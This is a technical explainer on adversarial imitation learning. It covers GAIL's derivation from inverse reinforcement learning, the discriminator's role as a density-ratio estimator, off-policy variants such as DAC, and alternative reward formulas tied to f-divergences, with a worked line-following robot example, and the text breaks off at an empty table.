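# Discriminator-Derived Rewards in Adversarial Imitation Learning

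## Learning behaviour from demonstrations

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the learner, learns a task by copying an expert. The learner receives no score for the task itself. A second program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's recorded behaviour from the learner's, and the learner receives a reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

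People use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as an example. Drivers balance several aims at once, but few could write down how much weight they give each one.

### A robot on a line

A small wheeled robot has to follow a line painted on a floor. At each step it is in one of two states, on the line or off it, and it has two actions, steering and coasting. Steering turns the wheels towards the line, and coasting leaves their direction unchanged. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. Here, the robot is on the line at the next step if it steers and off the line if it coasts. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A reward is a number attached to each step. In this example,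 the robot's designer gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins on the line and 0 for every other step.

An episode is one run of the task, and this robot always starts on the line. The discounted return of an episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, the sum of its rewards with each later one multiplied by another factor of γ. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, interprets the discount as a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the episode enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. With γ = 0.8, the robot's episodes last five steps on average, and a robot that always steers has an expected return of 5.

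Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return, usually by trial and error. In imitation learning, the learner has no reward, only demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions.

### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For a finite set of actions, this means minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, as Santana (2025) sets out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. If the expert steered in 98 of 100 recorded steps on the line, the best-fitting policy steers there with probability 0.98. Training uses only the recorded data, so the learner doesn't need to run the robot.

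A good expert rarely leaves the line, so the demonstrations contain little about how to return to it. Suppose the clone coasts by mistake in 1% of its steps on the line and, with no data on how to recover, stays off the line for the rest of the run. On average, it spends 0.44 steps off the line in a 10-step run and 36.6 in a 100-step run, an increase of about eighty times for a run ten times as long.

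*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on compounding error. A policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can incur an extra cost of up to T²ε over T steps, if no single step costs more than 1. Some problems show this quadratic growth. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra cost then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. But DAgger needs an expert it can query during training, which Ho and Ermon's setting rules out.

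Researchers have disagreed about how bad the problem is in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can do better than quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that cloning with the loss above loses reward only in proportion to the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, the learner's class of policies includes the expert's, and one policy serves every time step. Quadratic growth returns when the learner has to fit a separate policy for each step.

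The problem can be worse for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as torques. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations, and imitating the expert well enough on the recorded data destabilises one of them. More complicated policies, or demonstrations that cover enough of the possible states, can avoid this problem. The theorem applies to any method that learns from the demonstrations alone, whatever its loss function, but not to methods that let the learner practise in the environment, such as adversarial imitation learning.

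Cloning is still widely used in robotics despite these problems. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, report that nearly every recent large-scale robot policy is a clone that predicts a sequence of actions at a time. On Libero-10, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate was 19.8% when predicting one action at a time and 88.7% when predicting sequences. On the 90 tasks of Libero-90, the rates were 68.9% and 89.2%. They find that predicting sequences helps partly because the policy acts on a slightly older observation, in which less error has built up. Cloning is therefore a serious competitor to methods that have to practise in the environment, and those methods should offer some benefit that justifies the practice.

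### Inferring the expert's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so, then trains a policy on that reward. The reward also applies to states that the demonstrations never reached, so a robot that earns 1 for being on the line has an incentive to return to it. Ho and Ermon therefore regard compounding error as a problem for methods that fit single decisions, but not for IRL, which ranks whole trajectories.

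Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the problem, characterises the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The demonstrations also do not determine a unique policy if the learner matches only a summary of them. A way of counting what a policy does helps to explain why.

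The occupancy measure ρ is that count. It records how often, with later steps discounted, a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Take a policy that steers with probability 0.75 in both states. Let x be its discounted number of steps on the line and y its discounted number off it. The total x + y is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Every step on the line is either the start of the episode or the result of steering one step earlier, so

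x = 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 × (x + y) = 4

and y = 1. Splitting each state's total by the action probabilities gives 3 for steering on the line, 1 for coasting on it, 0.75 for steering off it and 0.25 for coasting off it.

A policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure. Here, dividing 3 by 3 + 1 gives the probability 0.75, and Ho and Ermon cite the general result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The occupancy measure also gives the expected return under any reward on state-action pairs, as the sum of ρ(s,a) × r(s,a). For the designer's reward, this sum is 4. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure therefore earns the expert's return under every such reward, including the designer's, which the learner is never given.

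Early IRL methods matched less than this. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only needs to match the expert's average feature totals. If the only feature is "on the line" and the demonstrations average a discounted total of 4, the policy above matches them, but so do a policy that steers with probability 0.8 on the line and 0.55 off it and one that steers with probability 0.7 on the line and 0.95 off it.

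*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) broke such ties with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random of the candidates that fit because that choice adds no assumptions beyond what the data require. Entropy measures randomness, and the three policies have discounted total entropies over an episode of 2.81, 2.69 and 2.64 nats. The policy that steers with probability 0.75 everywhere has the highest total, so the principle selects it.

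Policies selected in this way have a common form, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They are "soft-optimal": the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards. In full,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

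Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

with s′ the next state. Better actions are exponentially more probable, but no action has probability zero, so the model can treat an expert's lapses as lapses. For the robot the sums are short. If each step on the line pays R, then V(on) exceeds V(off) by exactly R, since the two states offer the same choices with the same consequences and differ only in the current payment. Steering therefore beats coasting by 0.8R in either state, and the odds in its favour are exp(0.8R) to 1. A reward of about 1.37 gives odds of 3 to 1, the policy above. A reward of 5 gives about 55 to 1. The size of the reward now carries information about how reliable the expert is, whereas an ordinary optimal policy is the same for R = 1 and R = 100.

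Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed the fastest route. Their version measured the randomness of whole paths, which works when the outcome of each action is certain. When outcomes are partly random, it can overvalue risky actions. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a loss of 100 the other half, and the path-based model acts as if the agent could choose the good outcome for a penalty of log 2. The later version, maximum causal entropy, which Ho and Ermon build on, avoids this mistake by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

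Maximum entropy determines the policy but not the reward. Rewarding the robot about 1.10 each time it steers, wherever it is, produces the same soft-optimal policy as rewarding it 1.37 for each step on the line, because the two rewards differ by a shaping term, a kind of change to the reward that never alters the optimal policy. If the steering were wired backwards, however, the reward for being on the line would teach the robot to coast, while the reward for steering would teach it to drive off the line.

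### Telling expert from learner

Adversarial methods replace the hand-chosen features with a classifier. The classifier is trained on state-action pairs, half from the expert and half from the learner, and for each pair it outputs D, its estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. Training usually minimises the log loss, also known as cross-entropy, which is −log D for an expert pair and −log(1 − D) for a learner pair. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the pair came from the expert and 2.30 if it came from the learner, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

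Suppose a given pair turns up with frequency a in the expert's data and b in the learner's. The average penalty on it is proportional to −a log D − b log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives a/D = b/(1 − D), and so the best output is

D = a/(a + b)

The table applies this to an expert that steers with probability 0.75 and a learner that flips a fair coin.

| State and action | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | Best D |
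|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, steer | 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| On the line, coast | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Off the line, steer | 0.75 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Off the line, coast | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |

In the third row, steering when off the line scores below one half, even though the expert is more likely than the learner to steer there. The score is low because the expert is seldom off the line, and D depends on where the expert goes as well as on what it does there.

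*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed the generative adversarial network, which trains a classifier against a changing opponent to produce data such as images. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples. The other, the discriminator, is the classifier described above, with real data in place of the expert's. Training alternates between one or more discriminator steps that lower its log loss and one generator step that raises it. When the discriminator is the best possible, the generator's objective is, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. At that point D is one half everywhere, which is no better than guessing.

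That theory assumes unlimited capacity and a perfect discriminator at every step. In practice, an early generator is so poor that the discriminator rejects its samples with near certainty, and log(1 − D) then gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator maximise log D instead, which has the same end point but provides a much stronger signal early in training.

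GAIL replaces a GAN's generator with a policy and its real data with demonstrations, and uses the discriminator's output as the learner's reward. This reward is unusual because nobody designed it to describe the task, it changes whenever the discriminator updates, and in theory it becomes constant when the learner matches the expert. What behaviour does maximising it produce? Can the finished reward be used to train a new learner, perhaps a robot whose steering works differently? And since no real discriminator is perfect, how might a learner get the expert's score without doing the expert's task?

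## The GAIL training loop, from classifier to reward

In theory, a learner that keeps maximising the reward from a continually retrained discriminator ends up with the expert's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon derived this result from inverse reinforcement learning. They asked which policy results from inferring a reward from the expert and then training a learner on it, and found a way to reach that policy without completing the first step.

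### From inferring a reward to matching the expert

The derivation starts from maximum causal entropy IRL and allows any function of state and action as the reward. That much freedom lets IRL fit the accidents of a small dataset, so Ho and Ermon add a regulariser, a penalty ψ(r) on the choice of reward r. The penalty has to be convex, which means that the average of two rewards never costs more than the average of their penalties. The original argument uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, IRL chooses the r that maximises

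E_expert[r] − max_π (E_π[r] + H(π)) − ψ(r)

Here E[r] is the expected discounted return under r, and H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy. The first term is the expert's return, and the second is the best score any policy can get, including a bonus for randomness. IRL therefore looks for a reward under which the expert does well compared with every alternative. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy with the highest E_π[r] + H(π) for that reward.

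Both stages act on the same quantity, which is easier to see with occupancy measures in place of policies:

L(ρ, r) = Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a)) × r(s,a) − H(ρ) − ψ(r)

IRL picks r to make L large, and reinforcement learning picks ρ to make it small. The valid occupancy measures form a convex set, and L is convex in ρ and concave in r. Under these conditions the order of the two choices doesn't affect the solution, so the reward can respond to the policy instead of the other way round. Once r takes its best value for each policy, it drops out of the problem, and what remains is to find the policy that minimises

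ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)

The convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*, equals the largest lead that any reward can give the expert over the learner, after subtracting that reward's penalty. By Proposition 3.2 of the GAIL paper, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and the regulariser ψ determines what "close" means.

Without a penalty on the reward function, the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Suppose the expert robot's discounted count for steering on the line is 3 and the learner's is 1.5. A reward of 1,000 for that state-action pair gives the expert a lead of 1,500, and larger rewards increase the lead without limit. The lead stays finite only if the two occupancy measures agree on every pair. In optimisation terms, the rewards are Lagrange multipliers for the constraints that the learner's count equal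 the expert's on each pair.

Exact matching is impractical because the expert's occupancy measure is known only from samples. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the limited demonstrations, and a learner that matched the data exactly would have to avoid all of them. Abbeel and Ng's method corresponds to a regulariser at the other extreme, with no penalty on weighted sums of chosen features (up to a limit on the weights) and an infinite penalty on everything else. This method scales to large problems but can fail to reproduce the expert if no such sum explains the expert's behaviour.

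### The regulariser that turns into a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that permits almost any reward and still tolerates small mismatches. Their regulariser requires rewards to be positive and charges the following amount, averaged over the expert's state-action pairs:

g(r) = r − log(1 − e^(−r))

The formula becomes clearer after a change of variable. Any positive reward can be written as r = −log(1 − D) for some D between 0 and 1, and g then equals −log D − log(1 − D). This penalty is lowest, at 1.39, when D is one half, and reaches 4.62 when D is 0.01 or 0.99. Substituting it into the definition of ψ* cancels the terms in which r multiplies the expert's occupancy and leaves

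ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max over D of Σ ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a))

The right-hand side is the negated log loss of a classifier that separates expert pairs from learner pairs. Finding the best reward for this regulariser is therefore the same as training the best discriminator.

At its maximum, the expression equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. For the expert that steers with probability 0.75 and the learner that flips a coin, the best discriminator's average losses on the two sources add up to 1.27. Guessing would give 1.39. The difference of 0.11 is the divergence under Ho and Ermon's definition, which gives twice the usual value. GAIL minimises this divergence minus λH(π), where λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. When λ is zero, a learner that reaches the minimum matches the expert exactly.

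### What the discriminator's output measures

The best discriminator contains more information than a verdict on each pair. Divide each occupancy measure by its total so that it sums to one, and suppose a particular pair accounts for 0.30 of the expert's behaviour and 0.10 of the learner's. The formula D = a/(a + b) gives

D = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

and D/(1 − D) = 0.75/0.25 = 3. That is the density ratio, the expert's occupancy of the pair divided by the learner's. Its logarithm, 1.10, is the logit, log D − log(1 − D). A discriminator trained only to label samples can therefore estimate the ratio of two distributions without estimating either of them.

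The ratio is correct only if training uses equal numbers of expert and learner pairs. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) states this assumption in its derivation by Bayes' rule. With four learner pairs for every expert pair, the best output in the example falls to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43, and D/(1 − D) gives 0.75 instead of 3.

Baram and colleagues also split the density ratio into an action factor and a state factor. When the coin-flipping learner steers off the line, these factors are 1.5 and 0.5, and their product, 0.75, corresponds to the score of 0.43 in the earlier table.

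### One round of training

A real discriminator is a neural network with weights that training adjusts gradually, and so is the policy. Ho and Ermon's algorithm starts both at random and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to lower its log loss on those trajectories and the demonstrations.
3. Score every recorded pair with the new discriminator, using −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward.
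4. Take one reinforcement learning step towards actions that led to higher total scores.

The reward in the third step is the r from the derivation, one of several formulas in use. The GAIL paper defines D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, so the same quantity appears there as a cost of log D. The fourth step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy's action probabilities.

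With the best discriminator, the coin-flipping robot's rewards are 1.10 for steering on the line, 0.51 for coasting on it, 0.56 for steering off it and 0.22 for coasting off it. Steering also leads to the line, where the coin-flipping policy collects 0.41 more at the next step than it would off the line, or 0.33 more after applying the discount of 0.8. Counting present and future rewards, steering earns 0.92 more than coasting on the line and 0.67 more off it, so the round's policy update makes steering more likely in both states.

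If the learner trained to completion on these rewards, it would steer every time, whereas the expert steers only three times in four. The discriminator would then need updating. Against a learner that always steers, its best output for steering on the line is 3/(3 + 5) = 0.375, which gives a reward of only 0.47. Its best output for coasting on the line, which this learner never does, is 1, and the reward is unbounded. The next updates would push the policy back towards coasting. The size limit on each policy step, introduced to control noise in the gradient, also reduces this overshooting. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a similar failure in image generation, where a generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator produces too little variety.

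When the learner steers three times in four, every discriminator output is 0.5 and every state-action pair gets a reward of 0.69. If all runs have the same length, every policy then gets the same total reward, so the reward no longer favors any change to the learner's policy. In practice, the algorithm takes only one gradient step on the discriminator per round, so its rewards are always approximate and a little out of date.

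### Why the score has to serve as a reward

A GAN doesn't need reinforcement learning because every operation between the generator's noise input and the discriminator's score is differentiable. Backpropagation works backward through these operations to calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the score.

In imitation learning, this chain breaks in two places. The program draws each action at random from the policy's probability distribution, and ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through the draw. The environment then turns the action into the next state according to dynamics the learner doesn't know. A robot can observe that it left the line after coasting, but it has no formula for how a slightly different wheel angle would have changed its position. The discriminator's gradient might show which states look more like the expert's, but the learner can't work out which changes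 to its weights would lead to them.

GAIL works around both gaps using the likelihood-ratio estimator, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. For each recorded pair, the estimator multiplies the gradient of log π(a|s) by the discounted sum of scores from that step onwards. Averaged over many trajectories, these products give the direction in which the policy's expected score increases fastest. The calculation uses the discriminator's scores and samples from the environment, without needing the discriminator's gradient or a model of the environment. A score used this way is an ordinary reward, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

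The gradient estimate is noisy because it credits each action with everything that happened afterwards, including the effects of chance and of later actions, so it requires many trajectories. Baram and colleagues instead tried to make the steps between the policy and the discriminator differentiable. They rewrote each action as a mean plus scaled random noise, which makes it differentiable, and trained a second network to predict the next state. On the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot, their method scored 3,670 with four demonstrations, compared with 3,614 for GAIL. The gain is under 2%, and they took the GAIL score from the original paper instead of rerunning the method. Like the discriminator, the added prediction network must also be updated as the learner's behaviour changes.

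### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 17 controls walk. They trained an expert on each task's true reward with TRPO and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. The learners trained without the true reward, which Ho and Ermon used to measure the results. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two older methods that match chosen features, using the same policy network for all of them.

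| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 25 | −70 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

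GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every setting. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioral cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 demonstrations. The feature-matching methods did well on the simplest tasks, often matching GAIL, but scored worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot.

Reacher, where the task is to move a two-jointed arm to a target, was the exception because cloning learned it from fewer demonstrations than GAIL did. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored below the random policy. A small entropy bonus improved its score from −67.2 to −32.4, still well behind cloning. Ho and Ermon did not use this bonus, which comes from maximum entropy IRL, on the other eight tasks.

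The large gaps between GAIL and cloning are also partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) copied this set-up, keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration, and explains that both studies thinned the data to make imitation harder. It also reports that cloning is competitive with GAIL when full trajectories are used. The 2016 results therefore support the narrower claim that GAIL needs much less expert data than cloning when that data is scarce and the learner can practise freely.

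Human demonstrations are a harder test, since people vary and nobody knows the reward they follow. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe et al., 2020) used 45 minutes of recorded traffic on a Los Angeles highway. A simulator replayed the traffic while a trained policy drove one of the cars. Cloned policies predicted the real driver's movements well over short periods but then drifted away, as expected from compounding error. GAIL policies were more stable over longer periods. Of all the models tested, only they and a hand-written controller stayed on the road for extended stretches.

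GAIL has done less well as a baseline in some recent work. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), which introduces a competing method, GAIL's training was unstable and its final success rate was low on all but one of the simulated manipulation tasks. The exception was placing an object on a shelf, where GAIL had the best result.

### The cost of practice, and how to reduce it

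GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Kostrikov and colleagues note that it can learn most of the standard simulated tasks from about 200 expert steps but may need as many as 25 million steps of its own. Ho and Ermon used that many for Hopper and similar tasks, in 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, and 75 million for Humanoid, in 1,500 rounds. Few physical robots could practise for that long. TRPO needed a comparable number of steps to train the experts from the true reward, so replacing the reward with demonstrations did not shorten practice.

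Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents and found little benefit in most environments. The cloned policy usually deteriorated early in training because the discriminator and the network that estimates future rewards were both randomly initialized and provided poor training signals.

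GAIL is wasteful mainly because it compares the expert with the current policy, so after each update it discards the old trajectories and collects new ones. Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) instead stores every step in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy on samples from it. The policy learns with TD3, an "off-policy" algorithm, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy. Because the discriminator keeps changing, stored rewards would soon be out of date, so DAC recomputes each step's reward with the latest discriminator whenever it samples that step.

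DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL, on average. With four demonstrations, it outperformed GAIL on every task in the comparison within the first million steps. Part of the saving comes from TD3, but the discriminator's training also changes. It now maximises

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_buffer[log(1 − D(s,a))]

The second average covers a mixture of all the policies so far, whereas the original objective covers only the current one. Multiplying each buffer term by the importance weight ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_buffer(s,a) would correct for this by making pairs count in proportion to how often the current policy visits them. Kostrikov and colleagues omit the weight because the two densities are hard to estimate, and errors in the estimates would make the discriminator's updates erratic. They report that the method works well without it.

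Without the weight, D compares the expert with the average behaviour in the buffer instead of the learner's current behaviour. Suppose a pair makes up 0.30 of the expert's behaviour and 0.30 of the learner's current behaviour, but only 0.10 of the buffer. The correct output is 0.5, but the unweighted discriminator gives 0.75, so the learner keeps getting extra reward for a pair it already visits as often as the expert. The error shrinks as newer behaviour fills the buffer. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) notes that the unweighted objective doesn't guarantee successful imitation, especially when the buffer is far from the current policy.

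Theory now explains part of DAC's success. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) prove that training still converges without importance weights if the discriminator uses only recent policies. The number of policies in this window must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of updates, so a run of 10,000 updates would allow, very roughly, well under 100 policies. The proof relies on small policy updates, which keep neighbouring policies similar and recent data nearly current. It also uses the fact that occupancy measures form a convex set, so any mixture of them is the occupancy measure of a single policy. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with one slightly outdated learner, for which it has many times more data than for the current policy alone.

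In experiments on small grid-world rooms, training on a window of 32 policies matched the expert after about 1,000 steps. Training on the current policy alone took 10,000 steps to match the expert in the smallest room and had not done so by then in the two larger ones. Every window larger than one policy also did better on three simulated locomotion tasks, although the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

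The proof doesn't extend to DAC itself, which keeps the whole history. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this works in practice and leave it as an open problem. The evidence for keeping the whole history is mainly empirical. Orsini and colleagues found that the discriminator did best with the largest replay buffers, and that the three off-policy algorithms they tried needed far fewer steps than PPO, a close relative of TRPO. *Learning from Guided Play* (2021), which trains a separate discriminator for each of several tasks, also leaves out the weights. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) instead rewrites the matching objective so that it doesn't need samples from the current policy. That removes the mismatch in principle, but Chen and colleagues describe the new objective as harder to optimise.

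### What the discriminator sees

The learner can match the expert only on what the discriminator takes as input. GAIL's discriminator takes a state and an action, so training it requires a record of the expert's actions. A video of a person walking doesn't provide this record, because it shows the positions of the limbs but not the muscle forces that moved them.

Torabi, Warnell and Stone's *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2019) introduces GAIfO, which follows the same loop but replaces the action in the discriminator's input with the next state, giving D(s,s′). The paper adapts Proposition 3.2 to show that the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure over transitions, which records how often one state follows another.

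The change makes no difference for the line-following robot, because the next state shows whether the robot steered or coasted. If the robot had two ways of steering with the same effect, the discriminator could not distinguish them, and the learner could use either. Matching transitions therefore no longer determines a unique policy. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they aim to reproduce the expert's effect on the environment, not its exact actions.

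In simulation, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL without access to the expert's actions. Both matched the expert at swinging a pendulum upright, while a method that first inferred the missing actions and then cloned them did badly. Torabi and colleagues also trained GAIfO on images. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the discriminator received three consecutive frames. The learner fell short of the expert, which had trained on exact positions and velocities, but it matched a policy trained on images with the true reward. This suggests that the images limited its performance more than the missing actions did.

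A discriminator can also take single states as input, without the action or next state, but this loses more information. If the state records only position, a runner going clockwise round a track visits the same states as one going anticlockwise, so the discriminator cannot distinguish them. Torabi and colleagues warn that matching states alone may fail on cyclic tasks for this reason.

Leaving actions out of the discriminator's input often does little harm in practice. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators given only states did almost as well as those also given actions, and that leaving out the actions improved results with human demonstrations. In one task, a simulated hand had to open a door. The human demonstrators could stop when they judged the task complete, but every learner's episode lasted exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this forced the learner to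 make a similar movement at a different speed. It would then pass through similar positions using different actions, and a discriminator that received the actions could penalise it even when the door opened.

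## Formulas that turn the discriminator's output into a reward

Ho and Ermon's −log(1 − D) is one way to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Other formulas can encourage different behavior in the learner, even with the same discriminator.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split the reward calculation into two steps. The discriminator estimates the density ratio, x = D/(1 − D), and a formula then maps x to a reward. They note that earlier researchers mostly tried to improve the estimate and gave little attention to the formula.

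### Four formulas

The table compares the four best-known formulas. The logit, h, equals log x.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign | Bounds | Divergence attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Positive | No upper bound | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Negative | No lower bound | None named |
| h | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either | None | Reverse KL |
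| −h·exp(h) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | Positive below D = 0.5, negative above | At most 0.37, no lower bound | Forward KL |

The first three formulas rank single state-action pairs in the same order, but they can rank whole runs differently because the learner maximises a sum of rewards over many steps. For example, suppose the two steps of one run score 0.9 and 0.1, while both steps of another score 0.5. Ignoring the discount, −log(1 − D) gives totals of 2.41 for the first run and 1.39 for the second, so the first ranks higher. The order reverses under log D, where the totals are −2.41 and −1.39, and the runs tie under the logit, where both totals are zero.

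The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Forward KL averages log x over the expert's behaviour, so it is large when the learner leaves out something the expert does. Reverse KL averages −log x over the learner's behaviour, so it is large when the learner does something the expert never does. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often, and the learner can only produce a single cluster of paths. Minimising forward KL spreads the cluster over both sides and the obstacle between them, while minimising reverse KL puts it on one side.

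Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, uses the discriminator's logit, h, as the reward. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) connected this reward to reverse KL and proposed a forward-KL counterpart, −h·exp(h), which they named FAIRL. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) object that AIRL doesn't minimise reverse KL, because the training of its specially structured discriminator relies on biased importance weights. The connection to reverse KL holds for the logit of an unrestricted discriminator, the version Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse.

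The name "GAIL reward" is ambiguous. Ghasemipour and colleagues use it for log D, as does *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), while Orsini and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues use it for −log(1 − D). The original GAIL paper uses a cost of log D, which becomes the reward −log(1 − D) in this report's notation because the paper's D has the opposite meaning. The difference matters because log D changes most when D is small, so it mainly discourages behaviour that the expert avoids. −log(1 − D) changes most when D is large, so it mainly encourages behaviour that the learner neglects.

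### From a divergence to a reward

All the divergences in the table belong to one family, the f-divergences. With both occupancy measures scaled to sum to one, an f-divergence is

D_f = Σ ρ_π(s,a) × f(x)

where x = ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Convexity guarantees that D_f is never negative. If f is strictly convex, D_f is zero only when the learner matches the expert.

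A reinforcement learning step treats the reward as a fixed number for each pair, even though x depends on the policy. To find which fixed reward lowers D_f, suppose a policy step slightly increases ρ_π for one pair. The pair's contribution to the divergence is ρ_π f(ρ_E/ρ_π), and its derivative with respect to ρ_π is

f(x) − x f′(x)

The second term appears because x falls as ρ_π rises. A fixed reward changes the learner's return by r for each unit of extra occupancy, so maximising the return lowers the divergence as fast as possible when

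r = x f′(x) − f(x)

Adding a constant to this reward makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, because the learner can only move occupancy from one pair to another.

Several papers contain this rule. Ni and colleagues derive the same expression with the opposite sign and use it to adjust a reward function instead of a policy. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) proves the rule for policy gradients. *f-Policy Gradients* (2023) has an equivalent version that applies f′ to the ratio of the learner's density to the target's. The rule assumes a perfect discriminator and a small policy step, after which the discriminator has to be updated to match the new policy.

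Applying the rule to the three named divergences gives the following rewards.

| Divergence | f(x) | x f′(x) − f(x) | The same reward in terms of D, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
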